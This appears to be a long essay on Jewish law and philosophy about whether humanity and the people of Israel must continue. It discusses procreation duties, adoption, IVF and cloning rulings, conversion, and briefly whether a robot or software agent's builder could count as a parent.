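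David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm. He cites the vote as a rare win for the school of Shammai and as evidence that a religious tradition can contain views like his. *Benatar and the House of Shammai* (2018) examines how well the passage supports him. One difficulty is that the Hebrew never identifies which school took which side.

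Ephraim Urbach, a historian of rabbinic thought, doubted that the schools were discussing humanity. The story appears nowhere else in rabbinic literature, rabbis did not normally settle philosophical questions by voting, and the gloomy conclusion is out of character even for Shammai's school. Elsewhere, rabbis use the same phrase about particular sinners, above all a man who studies the Torah with no intention of practising it. Urbach thought the schools were arguing about such a man. The 2018 article points out that this proposal is radical, because nearly all medieval and modern commentators think the debate concerns humankind.

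If they are right, the words "now that he has been created" matter a great deal. They may limit the conclusion to the time before creation, so that a person can regret existing and still have a duty to go on living. They may also be a way of dismissing the whole debate as theoretical, with no bearing on what anyone should do. The article's last suggestion draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Human life can look absurd from the outside, but nobody can live it from that viewpoint, and on this reading neither school really wins.

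Only the reading that limits the conclusion to the time before creation helps Benatar much, since someone deciding whether to have a child is asking about a person who does not exist yet. But the rabbis do not tell anyone to stop having children. In the Mishnah, the same two schools both require a man to have two children and differ only over whether one must be a girl. Whichever school thought creation a mistake still required its followers to continue the species, and a remark in a story could not have repealed that law.

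Rabbi Simon tells a similar story about the angels. When God was about to create Adam, Kindness and Justice were in favor, but Truth objected that humans would be all lies, and Peace that they would be all quarrels. God threw Truth to the ground. According to Rav Huna of Sepphoris, God created Adam while the angels were still arguing, then asked them what was left to argue about. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Fear, Freedom and the Goodness of Creation* notes that the vote in Eruvin seems to contradict Genesis, where God finds everything he has made "very good". Some rabbis read "very" as a reference to Adam, because the Hebrew word has the same letters as his name.

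In both stories the question is closed because humans already exist. That does not permit anyone to get rid of them. It also does not justify making a new kind of person, because the angels' objections are still unresolved for a being that nobody has made yet.

### What God promised Noah

In Genesis, God comes closer than anyone else to ending humanity. After the Flood, he resolves never again to strike down every living thing as he has done, and says the seasons and day and night will continue as long as the earth lasts (8:21–22). In Genesis 9, he tells Noah's family to be fruitful, lets them eat meat without its blood, and demands a reckoning for every human life, because he made man in his image. He then makes a covenant with Noah, his descendants and every animal from the ark, promising that no flood will ever again destroy all flesh. The rainbow will remind God of this promise.

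In the covenant with Noah, God rules out only another flood. His earlier resolution not to destroy all life again is broader because it does not mention water, though "as I have done" could limit it to floods. Nor does he say that the earth will last forever. In Sefaria's translation, Rav Ketina said the world would last six thousand years, followed by a thousand years of destruction. Abaye expected the destruction to last two thousand years and cited Hosea 6:2, "After two days He will revive us", which suggests that he did not expect a permanent end. But neither rabbi thought that God's promise to Noah had ruled out a catastrophe. God also does not promise to save people from one another, or from their own decision to have no children.

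The rainbow covenant does not settle whether people may end humanity, because God asks nothing of Noah in return. The relevant duties come a few verses earlier. The ban on murder, which the rabbis apply to non-Jews as well as Jews, rules out ending humanity by killing. Ending it by not having children is harder to rule out. If the commandment to procreate binds only Israel, as the Talmud's editors conclude in Sanhedrin, non-Jews could all stop having children without violating it. Anyone arguing that this is forbidden would have to rely on the duty to settle the world, and show that it binds non-Jews too.

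The promise after the Flood is therefore mainly a limit on what God will do. It covers only creatures of flesh and names no single nation, so it gives Israel no assurance beyond what everyone else receives. A machine is neither a descendant of Noah nor an animal, so God would not break the promise by sending a flood that destroyed only machines.

### Hans Jonas on why there should be people

The German-born Jewish philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) argued that humanity has a duty to go on existing, and tried to show this without relying on God's command. His *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) begins with the limits of older ethics. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" concerns people who are alive at the same time, and nobody used to worry about harming the sea by fishing, because nature seemed able to look after itself. But modern technology has effects that accumulate, cannot be undone and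 reach the whole biosphere. Prudence alone might lead people to protect nature, just as it keeps them from sawing off the branch they sit on. Jonas says, however, that all future generations sit on that branch too, and that "the survival of the species is more than a prudential duty".

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he turned this into a rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", as translated in transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023). He modelled the rule on Kant's categorical imperative but did not think it could be derived from Kant's own test, since one can imagine humanity ending without contradicting oneself. He based the duty on the idea of humanity rather than the rights of future people, because people who do not exist have no claim to be born. He argued that there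 must be beings who can take responsibility, because without them there would be no duties. He also held that humanity has no right to kill itself, even if an individual might have a right to die.

Jonas still had to explain why anything in nature would be worth preserving. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, he blamed scientific materialism for the denial that values are real. In his book, he answers with a study of purposes, moving from a hammer and a court of law to walking and the digestive organs. A hammer's purpose belongs to the people who make and use it, but a living body has purposes of its own, and Jonas thought this made its existence a good. His model for responsibility is a parent with a newborn, whose helplessness is enough to oblige the parent.

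Jonas meant readers to be able to follow this argument without accepting the Torah, but his Jewish writings show where some of it came from. In a 1968 essay for a journal of Reform rabbis, excerpted in Mosaic's *The Challenge of Modern Biology to Biblical Morality* (2016), he wrote that modern science had deprived man of the attribute of being in God's image. Man had become an object of his own science and then of his own technology, and would soon be able to make man "to specification". In Jonas's theology, as *Sacrifice and Repentance as Self-Restraint* describes it, human deeds also affect the destiny of God himself. The word "genuine" in his rule seems to depend on religious ideas like these. Survival in any form would not satisfy Jonas, so he needed an idea of what a human being should be, and in 1968 he took that idea from Genesis.

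One critical discussion, *Responsibility*, finds little in Jonas's work that is fundamentally social, because his account of how people relate to one another always goes back to biology. An argument from biology gives no reason why any particular people, including the people of Israel, should survive, because a people is held together by shared practices and memories.

Benatar's argument threatens Jonas's position more directly, though Benatar was not writing against him. He holds that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. An empty world would then be no loss. Jonas could reply that he never based the duty on the benefit to future people. He would then have to show that a world with responsible beings is better even if it is better for nobody. His derivation of human duties from purposes in nature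 also faces the old objection that facts alone do not establish what anyone ought to do. Isaiah did not face this problem with Hezekiah, because both accepted that God had given a command.

### People, the image of God or an inhabited earth

Jonas's argument could allow for artificial successors. If the aim is to keep responsible beings in the world, a machine that could bear responsibility might achieve that. According to his study of purposes, though, the machine would first need purposes of its own, which a hammer lacks.

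Isaiah says that God formed the earth to be inhabited, which on its own might cover almost any inhabitant. The rabbis read the verse more narrowly, quoting it to get a slave married or to decide whether a man's grandchildren count toward his duty to have children, so they have human families in mind. They also give a reason for caring about human beings in particular. God forbids murder because man is in his image, and in the next verse he tells Noah's family to multiply. Rabbi Jacob drew on this connection when he said that a man who has no children diminishes God's image.

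The concern is therefore for human beings as bearers of the image of God. The rabbis in these passages never had to separate humanity from the image, because every bearer they discuss is human. Genesis 5 offers some evidence against the argument that a made being with the image would be worth as much as a child, since Adam begets a son "in his own likeness, after his image", and the likeness there passes by birth. Even if a made being could have the image, it would be an additional bearer, and its existence would not excuse letting human beings die out.

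Rabbi Ishmael's lament adds a further condition for the people of Israel. Under Hadrian, Jews could still have sons who were human and bore God's image, but he did not think that was enough if fathers could not bring their sons into the covenant.

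## Can one fulfil the commandment without begetting a child?

Rabbi Ishmael doubted whether Jews should go on having sons whom they could not bring into the covenant. The Talmud also considers people in roughly the opposite position, who raise or teach someone else's child, and it comes close to calling them parents.

### Michal's five sons

In the passage of Sanhedrin 19b that Greene (2025) reproduces, Rabbi Joshua ben Korha teaches that when someone raises an orphan at home, Scripture credits that person "as if he gave birth to him". He bases this on II Samuel 21:8, which mentions five sons whom Michal, King Saul's daughter, bore to Adriel, although Adriel's wife was Michal's sister Merab. He explains that Merab bore the boys and died, and that Michal raised them. Rabbi Hanina draws the same lesson from the Book of Ruth, where the neighbours say that Naomi has a son, although the boy's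 mother is her daughter-in-law Ruth.

Rabbi Samuel bar Nahmani, citing Rabbi Jonathan, says that anyone who teaches Torah to another person's son is regarded as having begotten him. In the translation in Sefaria's *Jewish Identity*, his proof is that Numbers 3:1 introduces a list of the descendants of Aaron and Moses, but the list names only Aaron's sons. Aaron begot them and Moses taught them, so they count as Moses's sons too.

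The saying about orphans also appears in Megillah 13a, in connection with Pharaoh's daughter, who raised Moses. Peninei Halakha's *Adoption* points out that his own mother was alive and nursed him, so the saying covers more than children who have lost both parents.

These sayings are aggadah, but they have had some effect on law. Moses Isserles ruled that if a man raises an orphan and writes "my son" in a legal document, or the orphan writes "my father", the document is valid and nobody may treat it as a forgery. The Rabbinical Assembly's *International Seminar for Halakhic Study Text Sheet and Guide* (2021) pairs this ruling with one by Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century German rabbi, who applied the rule even to a child with two living parents if a childless man raises him as his son and heir.

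But these rulings only settle what people may truthfully call each other. According to Peninei Halakha, the commandment to honour parents does not technically oblige adopted children to honour the couple who raised them, though under Jewish ethics they owe that couple as much as any child owes a parent, and perhaps more. The only practical difference it finds is that an adopted son may perform a medical procedure that makes his father bleed, while a biological son may not.

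### Does raising a child discharge the duty?

A person can deserve credit as a parent without having fulfilled the commandment to procreate. Nobody in the Sanhedrin passage mentions "be fruitful and multiply".

Shlomo Kluger, a nineteenth-century rabbi, connected adoption with the commandment in a comment on the opening paragraph of *Even ha-Ezer*, the part of the *Shulchan Aruch* that deals with marriage. Breslev relates that Kluger himself was left homeless as a boy when his father died young, and that the preacher known as the Dubno Maggid took him in. Peninei Halakha cites Kluger's comment for the view that a couple who raise an orphan fulfil the commandment, because "as if he gave birth" is meant literally. Breslev says only that he "analyzes whether" adoption fulfils it, so Kluger may have raised the possibility without ruling on it.

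The literal reading has some merit. Rabbi Yohanan and Rava judged a father by whether the earth was inhabited, and a man who takes a starving child off the street may well keep one more person alive on it. The credit also has some legal force, as Isserles's ruling about documents shows.

Still, Peninei Halakha reports that other authorities do not take the comparison literally, and Bleich agrees with them. Tzvi Ashkenazi, Emden's father, quoted the saying about orphans when he asked whether a golem could count in a minyan. Bleich (1998) is certain, in a note to *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, that Ashkenazi did not mean that anyone could fulfil the procreation commandment by raising an orphan.

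The Talmud's examples also give the literal reading little support, since none is about a childless man. Michal, Naomi and Pharaoh's daughter were women, so on the majority view in the Mishnah the commandment did not bind them. Moses already had two sons, which was enough to fulfil it according to the school of Shammai. Rabbi Yohanan had pupils, but on his own ruling they evidently did not make up for the children he had buried.

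The credit also comes in degrees. Peninei Halakha extends it to people who give money for orphans, and says that the more significant their help, the truer it is that they have, as it were, given birth. The duty to have one son and one daughter has no such degrees. Even so, Peninei Halakha says that adoptive parents in one way do something greater than the commandment, because nobody obliged them to adopt.

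### The woman in the bath

A man can also beget a child without sleeping with its mother. The legal discussion of this goes back to a question about the High Priest, who had to marry a virgin. In Hagigah 14b–15a, scholars ask Ben Zoma whether the High Priest may marry a virgin who is pregnant. The Babylonian rabbi Samuel had boasted that he could have intercourse several times without drawing blood, so perhaps she had slept with a man like that. In Sefaria's translation, Ben Zoma answers that men like Samuel are not common, and that she may have conceived in a bath that contained a man's semen.

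Someone objects that Samuel himself taught that semen cannot fertilize unless it shoots out like an arrow. Hadran's *Chagigah 15* prints the editors' reply that it did shoot like an arrow when it left the man. The biology is doubtful, but the passage gave later lawyers a case of pregnancy without intercourse to consider. Ben Zoma did not need to say who the father was, because the question concerned only the woman.

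A story about the sage Ben Sira filled that gap. Dafyomi.co.il summarizes the version in the customs of the Maharil, a German rabbi of the early fifteenth century. The prophet Jeremiah's daughter bathed after him in a bathhouse, absorbed his semen and gave birth, and everybody testified to her piety. People called the boy Ben Zera, "son of seed". He was ashamed of the name and became Ben Sira. The Hebrew letters of "Sira" have the same numerical value as those of "Jeremiah".

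Two seventeenth-century commentaries on *Even ha-Ezer* used the story of Ben Sira in arguing about the commandment. A Reform responsum reprinted in Jacob and Zemer's *Sexual issues in Jewish law* traces the argument. In *Helkat Mehokek*, Moses Lima asks whether a man has fulfilled the commandment if his wife conceives in a bath, and whether the child is his in every respect. He then cites Ben Sira without answering the question.

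Samuel ben Uri Phoebus answers the question in *Beit Shmuel*, drawing on a note by the medieval French rabbi Perez of Corbeil. Perez says that a menstruating woman may lie on her husband's sheet but not on another man's, because she might become pregnant from semen left on it. In his view the child would bear no stigma, since no forbidden intercourse took place, but might one day marry his own sister because he doesn't know who his father is. Samuel reasons that the stranger's daughter can be the child's sister only if the stranger is his father, so a child conceived this way belongs in every respect to the man whose seed it was.

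The father in these cases does not intend to have a child, and may never learn that he has one. According to the Reform responsum, *Beit Shmuel*'s conclusion cannot be reconciled with donor insemination, which depends on the child belonging to the mother's husband. That objection to the conclusion is fair, but it does not address the reasoning about the sheet.

### Insemination and IVF

When doctors began to help couples conceive, rabbis could therefore treat the question as an old one. Bleich reports that most authorities hold that the father has no further duty even if the child was not conceived through intercourse. Broyde's *Cloning People and Jewish Law* quotes a survey by Yitzchok Breitowitz, who reports that most authorities treat in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which sperm and egg meet in a dish, like insemination with the husband's sperm. He adds that virtually all contemporary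 authorities regard the people who supply the egg and sperm as the child's parents. On this view, a man can fulfil the procreation commandment through IVF, or at the very least the duty to settle the world.

The "at the very least" reflects a disagreement. Broyde mentions a common argument that the procreation commandment requires a particular act, while the duty to settle the world requires only the result. If a nurse injects a man's sperm, he has achieved the result but arguably has not performed the act. Rabbi Yohanan's view does not fit this division very well, because he judged the procreation commandment itself by its result.

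The best-known dissenter is Eliezer Waldenberg, a twentieth-century Jerusalem judge. In Bleich's summary, Waldenberg argues that earlier authorities could accept pregnancy without intercourse because everything else about it was natural, including the fertilization of the egg. IVF, he says, changes "the order of creation", so the man does not fulfil the commandment by it. Avigdor Nebenzahl replied that only the location is unnatural, since the sperm and egg do in the dish what they would have done in the body. Nebenzahl's argument seems stronger, because Waldenberg would have to explain why fertilization in a dish matters more than conception from bathwater.

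Broyde adds that authorities who deny that a husband fulfils the commandment through these methods also tend to forbid them. Insemination involves immodesty and perhaps a forbidden emission of seed, and if it does not fulfil the commandment, nothing outweighs the offence.

Sperm donation complicates the question of who the father is. Moses Feinstein, the leading American Orthodox authority of his time, permitted a married woman to conceive with a non-Jewish donor's sperm if her husband agreed. Broyde notes that in such a case the child has no father under Jewish law. Much like Michal, the husband who raises the child is credited as a parent, but he has still not fulfilled the commandment. If the donor is Jewish, *Beit Shmuel*'s reasoning makes him the father, and he would seem to fulfil the commandment even if he never meets the child. Authorities also disagree over whether a man is the father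 of a child conceived with his sperm after his death.

### Does a clone have a father?

In 1996 a Scottish team cloned a sheep, Dolly. They took the nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes, from an adult sheep's udder cell and put it into another ewe's egg after removing the egg's own nucleus. Bleich and Broyde both wrote soon afterwards, when human cloning seemed close. A clone has a gene donor but is made without sperm, so it tests whether the rulings on insemination depend on sperm or on something wider.

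Bleich begins with how an animal's species is determined. He cites a remark attributed to Chaim Soloveitchik, that a horse is a horse because its mother was a horse, whatever it looks like, and Elchanan Wasserman's principle that whatever comes out of a thing has that thing's status. The Talmud leaves unresolved whether an animal's species also depends on "the seed of the father", so it is uncertain whether the offspring of a stag and a ewe is part deer. Bleich thinks the seed would matter because it is material from which the embryo grows, and that a cell from the cheek can serve the same purpose. If the law takes account of the father's seed, the person who supplies the nucleus is therefore the clone's parent. A woman who supplied it would be a mother, so the clone might have two mothers.

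Broyde thinks the woman who gives birth is the mother, even if she has no genetic connection to the child. He relies on Yevamot 97b, which concerns twins whose mother converts to Judaism while pregnant. Conversion cuts the twins off from their earlier relatives, but they still count as brothers because, Rashi explains, the same Jewish mother bore them. Broyde also argues that since a man who supplies half the genes through sperm is a father, a man who supplies all of them in the nucleus should be one too.

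Someone might object that a clone is the donor's twin, born late. If so, the donor has gained a brother, and the donor's father has another child. Broyde answers that siblings in Jewish law are people with a parent in common. He imagines identical twins who each have a clone made. All four people have the same genes, but each clone is the child of one twin and the nephew of the other.

Both authors give the clone a parent, and both insist that a clone born to a woman is fully human. They disagree about whether cloning can fulfil the commandment. Broyde thinks that a man who has no other way to have children, such as a soldier castrated by a land mine, fulfils it by cloning himself, or at least fulfils the duty to settle the world. Even if cloning were not enough, he suggests, it might release the man from having to try again, just as children born before a man's conversion release him in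 Rabbi Yohanan's view. Broyde calls these conclusions preliminary, and he concedes that someone could define the commandment as the joining of a man's and a woman's genetic material.

Bleich infers from Genesis that the child must come from sperm and egg, because the words "male and female" come just before "be fruitful and multiply" and the command is in the plural. He also says it would be strange if a childless man could fulfil the commandment by making a golem, a person formed from dust, with *Sefer Yetzirah*, the early mystical text that later readers used as a manual for such things. And if making a person were enough, he argues, the laboratory technician who made a clone would fulfil the commandment rather than the donor, who only provides a cell.

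The argument from grammar is weak. The rabbis who exempted women had to explain away the same plural, so it is awkward to base a rule about men on it. The argument about the technician is much stronger, because anyone who disagrees must say whether a person fulfils the commandment by making a child or by being the source of one. Broyde can choose the second answer, and then he only has to explain why one source is enough. His step from half the genes to all of them doesn't quite explain this, because Bleich objects to the kind of contribution, not the amount.

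A man's clones would also ordinarily all be boys, a practical difficulty that neither author raises. Two of them might satisfy the school of Shammai, but the school of Hillel requires a daughter.

### What the rulings depend on

Five things could plausibly make someone a parent in these cases: a genetic link, the child's birth from a woman, the child's being human, the intention to have a child, and the work of raising it.

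Sanhedrin gives a man credit for raising a child, but upbringing has no bearing on who the father is. Intention also seems to have no bearing, since *Beit Shmuel* treats the man in the bath as the father even though he did not intend to have a child. With the possible exception of Kluger, every authority here who says that a man has fulfilled the commandment requires the child to come from his body. This is not always enough. Resh Lakish holds that conversion can cancel the connection, a non-Jewish donor does not become a father, and Bleich holds that a cheek cell is the wrong kind of contribution.

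Birth from a woman matters mainly for identifying the mother and for showing that the child is human. Bleich reasons that if a woman carried a cloned chimpanzee embryo to term, Jewish law would regard the child as human. If a chimpanzee carried a human clone, the clone's human status would be in doubt. All the rulings assume that the child is human, and the commandment would presumably be meaningless otherwise.

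### An embryo, a robot and a software agent

None of these authorities ruled on the three cases that follow, so the conclusions are inferences from their reasons.

Suppose a laboratory could make an embryo from stem cells derived from a man's skin, without an egg or sperm, and that the embryo could grow into a child. The man would be in the same position as the donor of a clone. By Bleich's reasoning he would be a parent but would not have fulfilled the commandment, while Broyde's might allow that he had. But Broyde's case would be weaker here than for a clone, because he relies partly on how closely the process resembles ordinary pregnancy, and this process uses no egg.

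If the stem cells came from a spare IVF embryo, their genes would still trace back to a sperm and an egg, which might indirectly meet Bleich's condition. The couple who left that embryo frozen at the clinic could then be the child's parents in Jewish law without knowing it. On *Beit Shmuel*'s reasoning, their ignorance would not be an obstacle.

Broyde holds that a woman who carried the embryo and gave birth would be the mother, and that the child would be human. Bleich would still call the child human if it developed in an incubator, though he leaves open whether a court could punish its killer for murder in the usual way. Making the embryo would not by itself fulfil the commandment. JTA's *Jewish law doesn't ban cloning but experts warn it's still not kosher* quotes Wolpe as saying that embryos have no standing in Jewish law outside the womb. Even Rav Huna, who held that a father whose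 child had died had still fulfilled the commandment, required a birth.

A humanoid robot lacks the required genetic link. Bleich distinguishes the clone from the golem on this ground, since a clone has a human progenitor and a golem is made from dust. A robot made from metal and silicon has no human progenitor either. Wasserman's principle does not help the builder, because it concerns what a body produces, such as an egg or a young animal. Bleich's point about the technician also applies to robots. A factory robot has hundreds of makers, and if making were enough, it would be hard to say which of them had the child.

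Even if the robot were human in Jewish law, that would not help its builder much. Broyde cites a passage in the Jerusalem Talmud which he takes to mean that, when a creature's birth does not settle what it is, one should look at how it behaves, for instance whether it studies Torah or pulls a plough. A robot that passed such a test would be a person, but its builder would not obviously be its father.

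The builder may well want a child far more than the man in the bath did, and may spend years teaching the robot to walk and talk. This resembles the care that earned Michal her credit, but Michal's boys already had a mother who had borne them, as Naomi's boy had Ruth and Aaron's sons had Aaron. In all the Talmud's examples the credit goes to an additional parent, so giving it to someone who is the only parent would extend the principle considerably.

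A software agent raises the same difficulties as a robot, and it also has no body. Nobody bears it, feeds it or takes it in off the street. Its developer would have a better argument from Rabbi Jonathan's saying that whoever teaches another person's son Torah is regarded as having begotten him, especially if the developer had trained the agent on the Talmud. But the saying concerns a human pupil, and the agent is nobody's son. Even if the saying did apply, the developer would not have begotten anyone, just as Moses did not beget Aaron's children by teaching them.

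Either builder would have a better claim to a parent's credit if his work helped real children. Someone whose robot fed orphans, or whose software taught them Torah, would resemble the donors described in Peninei Halakha, and his credit would grow with the help the children received. He would still be obliged to have a son and a daughter of his own.

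## Does the covenant continue through descent, conversion or Torah?

In traditional Jewish law, parentage matters both for the commandment to have children and for Jewish status, since the child of a Jewish mother is Jewish. But a rabbinic court can convert people with no Jewish ancestors, and some Jewish thinkers hold that Israel is a people only because it has the Torah. Whether an artificial successor could continue the people of Israel depends on which of these ties sustains the people.

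### Promises to people not yet born

In Genesis 17, God makes an everlasting covenant with Abraham and his offspring in every generation. Every male in the household must be circumcised as its sign, including slaves bought from foreigners. The covenant does not simply follow descent. The slaves are circumcised but are not Abraham's descendants. His son Ishmael is both circumcised and a descendant, yet God says that the covenant will pass through Isaac, who has not yet been born.

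Jeremiah, who lived through the fall of Jerusalem to the Babylonians, reports a firmer promise (31:35–37). God says that Israel's offspring will stop being a nation only if the sun, moon and stars stop keeping their order, and that he will reject them for what they have done only if someone measures the heavens. This rules out misconduct, the obvious reason to end the covenant. A few verses earlier, God promises to write his Torah on the people's hearts, so Jeremiah doesn't seem to imagine the offspring lasting without it.

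The earlier terms at Sinai seem stricter. God says there that Israel will be his treasure "if you will obey My voice indeed", in the translation that the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals uses. The institute asks whether God could therefore reject a sinful Israel as he rejected the builders of the Tower of Babel. The passages are compatible if God guarantees the nation's existence but makes its special standing depend on its conduct.

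In Deuteronomy 29:13–14, Moses makes the covenant with both the Israelites who are present and those who are absent. The rabbis (Shevuot 39a) took the absent to be later generations and future converts. Isaac Abravanel, a fifteenth-century Portuguese statesman and Bible commentator, explained how the covenant could bind people not yet born by comparing it to a debt. Heirs take on what their father owed, and Israel owed God for its freedom from Egypt. The comparison fits descendants better than converts, who inherit no such debt and have to take it on themselves. At least one later generation also gave its own consent. In Sefaria's *Chosen?*, Joshua tells the generation after Moses that "you have by your own act chosen to serve the LORD", and they agree.

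### A Jewish mother or a court

The rabbis in Kiddushin 68b derive the rule that Jewish status follows the mother from Deuteronomy 7:3–4, where Moses forbids marriage with the peoples of Canaan because "he" will turn "your son" away from God. They infer that a Jewish woman's son counts as "your son" whoever his father was, while a non-Jewish woman's son is only hers. The inference rests on a pronoun, which is weak support. Moses and Joseph both married foreign women, and nobody in the Bible doubts that their sons are Israelites. A child still takes his tribe, and any priestly status, from his father.

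In 1983 the American Reform rabbis decided to presume that a child of one Jewish parent, mother or father, is Jewish, so long as the child confirms it by public acts of identification such as a bar mitzvah. This rule is looser than the Orthodox one about descent but stricter about conduct, since an Orthodox court would regard a Jewish woman's son as a Jew even if he did not know it.

In Yevamot 47 the rabbis describe a conversion in which the judges ask the candidate why he wants to join a people that is suffering and oppressed. If he says that he knows this and is not worthy, they accept him at once and teach him a few of the lighter and a few of the weightier commandments. He is circumcised, immerses himself in water, and is then an Israelite in every respect. He needs the court's consent to convert, but he cannot later undo the conversion. If he returns to his old religion, the law treats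 him as a Jewish apostate, and any marriage he makes with a Jewish woman is valid.

According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Jewish Peoplehood (1)*, Maimonides changed "at this time" to "in this world" in the Talmud's version of the judges' speech to a prospective convert, so that a warning about present hardship became an account of what Israel is. His judges also tell the candidate, much as Jeremiah promised, that God holds back any disaster large enough to destroy the Jews, and that they will persist while all the other nations cease.

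### Obadiah's prayers

In the synagogue, Jews pray to "our God and God of our fathers", which is awkward for a convert because his own fathers were not Jews. The Mishnah (Bikkurim 1:4) tells a convert who prays alone to say "God of the fathers of Israel" instead. The Jerusalem Talmud permits "our fathers", because Abraham is the father of many nations, including the convert's own. The phrase "father of many nations" comes from Genesis 17, which also promises the covenant to Abraham's offspring. Lookstein Center's *Building Jewish Identity* (2009) notes that the Jerusalem Talmud reports this permission as settled law, yet the argument revived in the twelfth century, when three cases arose at about the same time.

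The best-known answer from that century is Maimonides' letter to a learned convert named Obadiah (*Letter to Ovadia to Convert*). Modern accounts disagree about whether Obadiah had been a Christian or, according to *Maimonides and the Convert* (2003), a Muslim. Obadiah asked whether he could say "God of our fathers", "You who have chosen us" and "You who have brought us out of the land of Egypt".

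Maimonides tells Obadiah, a convert, to recite the prayers in full. Abraham taught people to give up idols and worship one God, and he passed that teaching on to his household. Anyone who later adopts Judaism is his disciple and a member of that household, so Abraham is the father of converts as well as of the descendants who keep his ways. Obadiah may say "Israel" instead of "us" when the prayers mention God bringing "us" out of Egypt, and instead of "our fathers" when they mention miracles, but he may also leave both phrases unchanged. Maimonides adds that most of the Israelites who left Egypt had themselves been idolaters until God sent Moses, so they too had to come in from outside. "Do not consider your origin as inferior", he writes, because born Jews trace themselves to Abraham, Isaac and Jacob, while Obadiah traces himself to God.

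This resembles Rabbi Jonathan's saying that whoever teaches another man's son Torah is regarded as having begotten him, but Maimonides gives the idea much more weight by having a teacher stand in for an ancestor in the daily prayers. In Kavvanah's 2026 interview *Sam Lebens- God’s Chosen People*, the philosopher Samuel Lebens concludes that for Maimonides God may have chosen Judaism but did not choose the Jews. That goes beyond the letter, in which Maimonides assures Obadiah that the Creator has "indeed chosen you". As a jurist, Maimonides also applied the rule that Jewish status passes through the mother, like other jurists.

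### Halevi's inherited capacity

The earlier Spanish poet and philosopher Judah Ha-Levi is less reassuring to converts in *The Kuzari, part I*. In this dialogue, a rabbi explains Judaism to the king of the Khazars, who is looking for the right religion. The rabbi says that a gentile who joins Israel "shares our good fortune without, however, being quite equal to us". The king complains that the rabbi had been pleasant until then.

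The rabbi's reason is that the capacity for contact with the divine is inherited. God gave it to Adam, and in each generation one heir received it, while his brothers were "like husks and rotten fruit". It passed from Adam to Abel, then to Seth after Cain murdered Abel, and eventually to Noah, Abraham, Isaac and Jacob. All of Jacob's sons had it, and from then on it belonged to a whole people. The capacity can stay hidden for a generation. Abraham's father Terah showed no sign of it but passed it on, just as some people take after a grandfather rather than a father. Disobedient Israelites also pass it on. A convert has to adopt the whole Jewish way of life, including circumcision, and can become pious and learned, but can't become a prophet.

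Several modern Israeli writers have called this racist. Strickman (2015), in *Misinterpreting Rabbi Judah Ha-Levi*, replies that the capacity is only for prophecy and gives nobody the right to rule others. To prophesy, an Israelite who has it must also keep the commandments and live in the Land of Israel while the Temple stands. Under these conditions nobody in Halevi's century could prophesy, so in practice a convert then lacked nothing that born Jews had.

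Strickman also argues that a convert's descendants can be prophets. Halevi says that God lets the convert "as well as his progeny" come very close to him, and Strickman thinks the convert's only handicap is that his parents did not conceive him in holiness. According to Lebens, the theologian David Novak similarly thinks that the child of two converts receives this capacity despite having no genealogical link to Jacob. If Strickman and Novak are right, then what Halevi calls descent amounts to having parents who live as Jews, and a family of converts could acquire it in a generation.

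Other readers don't think the special quality is biological. In one interpretation, published in The Lehrhaus, it is educational and spiritual, and every nation will eventually reach it. Micah Goodman thinks the rabbi in the dialogue doesn't speak for Halevi on this point, and he can cite the opening scene, where an angel visits a non-Jewish king. Strickman objects that nobody noticed this hidden message between 1140 and 2012, although he credits Isaac Heinemann in a footnote with having the idea first. The genealogy takes up so much of the argument that it is hard to believe Halevi didn't mean it.

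### A nation only through its laws

People who argue that the covenant continues through Torah usually quote Saadia Gaon, who led a Babylonian academy in the tenth century and wrote that Israel "is a nation only by virtue of its laws". He was arguing against those who said that God had cancelled the Torah and replaced it. In the draft translation in *Stage 3 · Saadia Gaon (882–942)*, he first cites the many laws that God calls an everlasting covenant. He then reasons that the laws must last as long as heaven and earth, because God has promised that the nation will last that long and Israel can't be a nation without them.

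Saadia therefore argues from the survival of the people to the survival of the Torah, without defining who belongs to the people. His argument requires the laws to be necessary for the nation, and it would still work if descent or conversion were necessary too. Quoting his sentence to show that anyone with the laws is Israel reverses the argument. Sefaria's study sheet *Shavuos* prints the sentence beside the words of Ruth, the Moabite whom tradition treats as the model convert. She mentions the people before God: "your people are my people, and your God, is my God".

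Still, Saadia gave Israel little else to distinguish it. Lebens (2024), in *Election Reductivism*, reconstructs his view as holding that God has never left humanity without a true religion, and that Judaism was not the first. On this account, the Jews are special because they have held on to theirs better than the other nations, most of which are now forgotten.

In a passage excerpted in Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Jewish Law Binds Jews*, Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, asks what becomes of Saadia's people when about 80 per cent of Jews no longer accept Jewish law as binding. If "laws" means laws that people keep, the nation has shrunk to about a fifth of its size. If it means laws that apply to people whether or not they keep them, the nation is intact, but something other than observance must determine to whom the laws apply.

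### Wyschogrod's family

The Orthodox philosopher Michael Wyschogrod (1928–2015) argued in *The Body of Faith* (1983) that God chose a family, in the flesh. He called this “carnal election” (Lebens 2025, *Michael Wyschogrod and the “Carnal Election”*).

Wyschogrod begins with the claim that the God of the Bible is a person, with a personality that suits some people better than others. God fell in love with Abraham, and he sees Abraham's face in Abraham's children, as a man sees his wife's face in their children. Wyschogrod thinks that God chose Abraham's family rather than the people who shared his ideas because God wanted to make bodies and families holy along with minds, which is why the covenant's sign is a cut in the flesh. A people chosen for its beliefs could also have resigned by giving them up, but the family cannot resign, because it is "in the service of God no matter what ideas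 it embraces or rejects".

Lebens rejects Wyschogrod's premise about love. Wyschogrod claims that any honest father has a favorite child, but Lebens says he has no favorite among his three. He prefers Jerome Gellman's view that God loves all peoples equally but has shown that love more openly to one, so that the rest can see what is in store for them. This is a good objection to Wyschogrod's account of why God chose Israel, but it is weaker against his account of how the choice continues, since God might have chosen a family for Gellman's reason and still intended the covenant to continue through descent.

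Sacks's criticism is more damaging there. He thought Wyschogrod had reduced being a Jew to a "state of being rather than of doing". Sacks drew on Joseph Soloveitchik, Wyschogrod's teacher, who distinguished a covenant of fate, which binds Jews because their enemies treat them alike, from a covenant of destiny, which they have only if they share a purpose. Wyschogrod explains the covenant of fate very well, but Sacks thought that a people held together by fate alone has no reason to care whether it lasts.

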